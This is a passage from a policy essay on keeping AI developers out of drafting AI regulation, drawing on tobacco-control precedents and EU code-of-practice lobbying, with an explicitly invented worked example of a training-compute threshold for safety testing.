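The AI safety groups that support strict regulation would have to pass the same test. Some employ people who used to work for a developer, or take donations from people who own shares in one. Suppose one of these groups gets a third of its income from Anthropic's shareholders and campaigns for a rule that Anthropic could afford more easily than its rivals. Even if the group is sincere and the rule is good, the group should not help draft it. An employee's past job at a developer is a weaker reason for exclusion, and disclosing it would normally be enough.

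Companies will also find others to speak for them. According to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*, large technology companies enlisted small businesses, or groups that claimed to represent small businesses, during the EU's debate on banning advertising that tracks people online. Officials can ask such groups who funds them, as they would ask a tobacco growers' association. But a small software company that honestly fears a new AI rule is not a front group just because Google agrees with it.

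### Hearing companies without negotiating with them

WHO let tobacco companies give evidence but not negotiate. In October 2000 they spoke at its public hearing and to its scientific committee, but they had no seat in the talks that followed. According to WHO, the committee consisted of scientists and tobacco control experts who advised it on regulation.

The EU tried something similar with its code of practice for general-purpose AI, but the separation was weaker. Euronews (2025) reported that thirteen experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting, and some 1,000 participants could comment. AI companies also had dedicated workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting groups, which the Commission justified by saying that the code was mainly addressed to those companies. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl concluded that this gave the companies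 "structural advantages".

Google made the opposite complaint in January 2025, telling the Commission that other participants "heavily outweighed" the developers, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. Both complaints can be true, since nearly 400 organisations took part but only the developers had their own workshops. Regular access to the people writing a text probably gives more influence over it than numbers do. Brando Benifei, who had helped to steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, said the developers had "obtained important concessions" in the final code, though parliamentarians had also secured provisions on fundamental rights and copyright (IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*). Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported that the two campaign groups complained to the EU's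 Ombudswoman in June 2025 about conflicts of interest in the drafting.

Even a hearing held only to gather evidence can be one-sided. Hawkins (2024), in *Tobacco Industry Engagement in the House of Commons*, studied a British parliamentary committee's inquiry into e-cigarettes in 2017 and 2018. Tobacco companies sent written evidence and testified in person, while nobody who doubted the products' health benefits gave oral evidence. Hawkins interviewed only four of the 16 committee members and staff, but the list of witnesses is public. Hawkins proposes that every witness declare conflicts of interest, that the committee appoint an independent adviser, and that public money help poorer or more distant witnesses attend. These remedies would suit an AI inquiry equally well.

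A regulator can listen to an industry without giving in to it. Ethiopia's regulator held a 30-day public consultation on its tobacco law in 2017. The national tobacco company, business associations and farmers objected, but the regulator "overwhelmingly sided" with the law's supporters, according to *Adopting a WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control-Based Tobacco Control Law*. Having an international treaty to compare the draft with helped the regulator. An AI regulator has no such standard for judging a company's objections.

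### A threshold for training runs, under three procedures

Suppose a country plans a law that requires independent safety tests for any model whose training takes more than a certain number of arithmetic operations. The operations used in training are commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) it learns from. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, above which it presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "imperfect but necessary".

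Now imagine that the country's developers have privately tested 12 models for the ability to carry out serious cyberattacks. These figures are invented.

| Training operations | Models tested | Models with the dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3 × 10²⁵ | 5 | 0 |
| 3 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ | 4 | 2 |
| Above 10²⁶ | 3 | 3 |

A threshold of 10²⁶ would catch three of the five dangerous models and no harmless ones. A threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ would catch all five, along with two harmless models whose makers would have to pay for unnecessary tests.

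In an open consultation, the developers recommend a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. They write, truthfully, that every model they tested above that level was dangerous and that the threshold would not burden any harmless model. They leave out the two dangerous models in the middle row. Universities send published research, which mostly concerns older models. Other people point out loopholes, such as improving a model after its main training run without using many more operations. The regulator learns the arguments and some of the law's weaknesses, but not what is in the table.

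The developers also keep a good deal of influence. They can repeat their case through trade associations, which cited legal sources at over three times the rate of individual businesses in Tran and colleagues' sample. They can ask for private meetings while the consultation is open. The volume of submissions can also be a problem. Britain's 2023 consultation on its tobacco bill received almost 120,000, about 90,000 of them probably from bots.

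Under the second procedure, the law first requires developers to report the training operations and test results of all their models, including unreleased ones, with penalties for false or incomplete answers. Developers can explain the figures at a public hearing, but the regulator's own staff write the threshold and show the draft to everyone at the same time. The law could also require developers to pay for checking the data, as governments may require of tobacco companies under the protocol on illicit trade (Tobacco Tactics).

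The regulator now has the whole table and can see that the choice is between missing two dangerous models and making two harmless ones undergo tests. Developers know the most about the figures, but they have no special authority on how much risk the public should accept. This is the best reason to take their evidence but keep them out of the drafting.

Developers still have some influence. They choose which tests to run and how hard to look, so a zero in the table may only mean that nobody looked properly. The regulator would need to repeat some of the tests itself. Developers may also insist that a low threshold is unworkable. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* recalls that Google once claimed it could not handle requests under the EU's "right to be forgotten", and now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year. A company that fails to persuade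 the regulator can still lobby parliament to overrule it.

Full exclusion means that the regulator neither hears from developers nor asks them for data. This is stricter than Article 5.3, whose guidelines allow necessary contact with the tobacco industry. The regulator can still test released models, read research and listen to whistleblowers. But if developers have not released the two dangerous models in the middle row, the regulator tests only the harmless ones in that range, finds nothing wrong below 10²⁶, and picks the threshold the developers wanted without speaking to them. A more cautious regulator might choose 10²⁵ and needlessly burden universities and small companies. Developers can also still lobby legislators and fund the research that the regulator reads.

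The threshold will also go out of date. If better methods cut the operations needed for a given ability to a third each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, which is below a fixed threshold of 3 × 10²⁵. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want governments to be able to change the number or replace the measure. A regulator that received compulsory yearly reports from the companies could anticipate the change, whereas one that relied on released models would notice it late. Yearly reports would also keep the regulator's staff in regular contact with the companies long after the law had passed, so the rules on meetings, shares and later jobs would have to be permanent.
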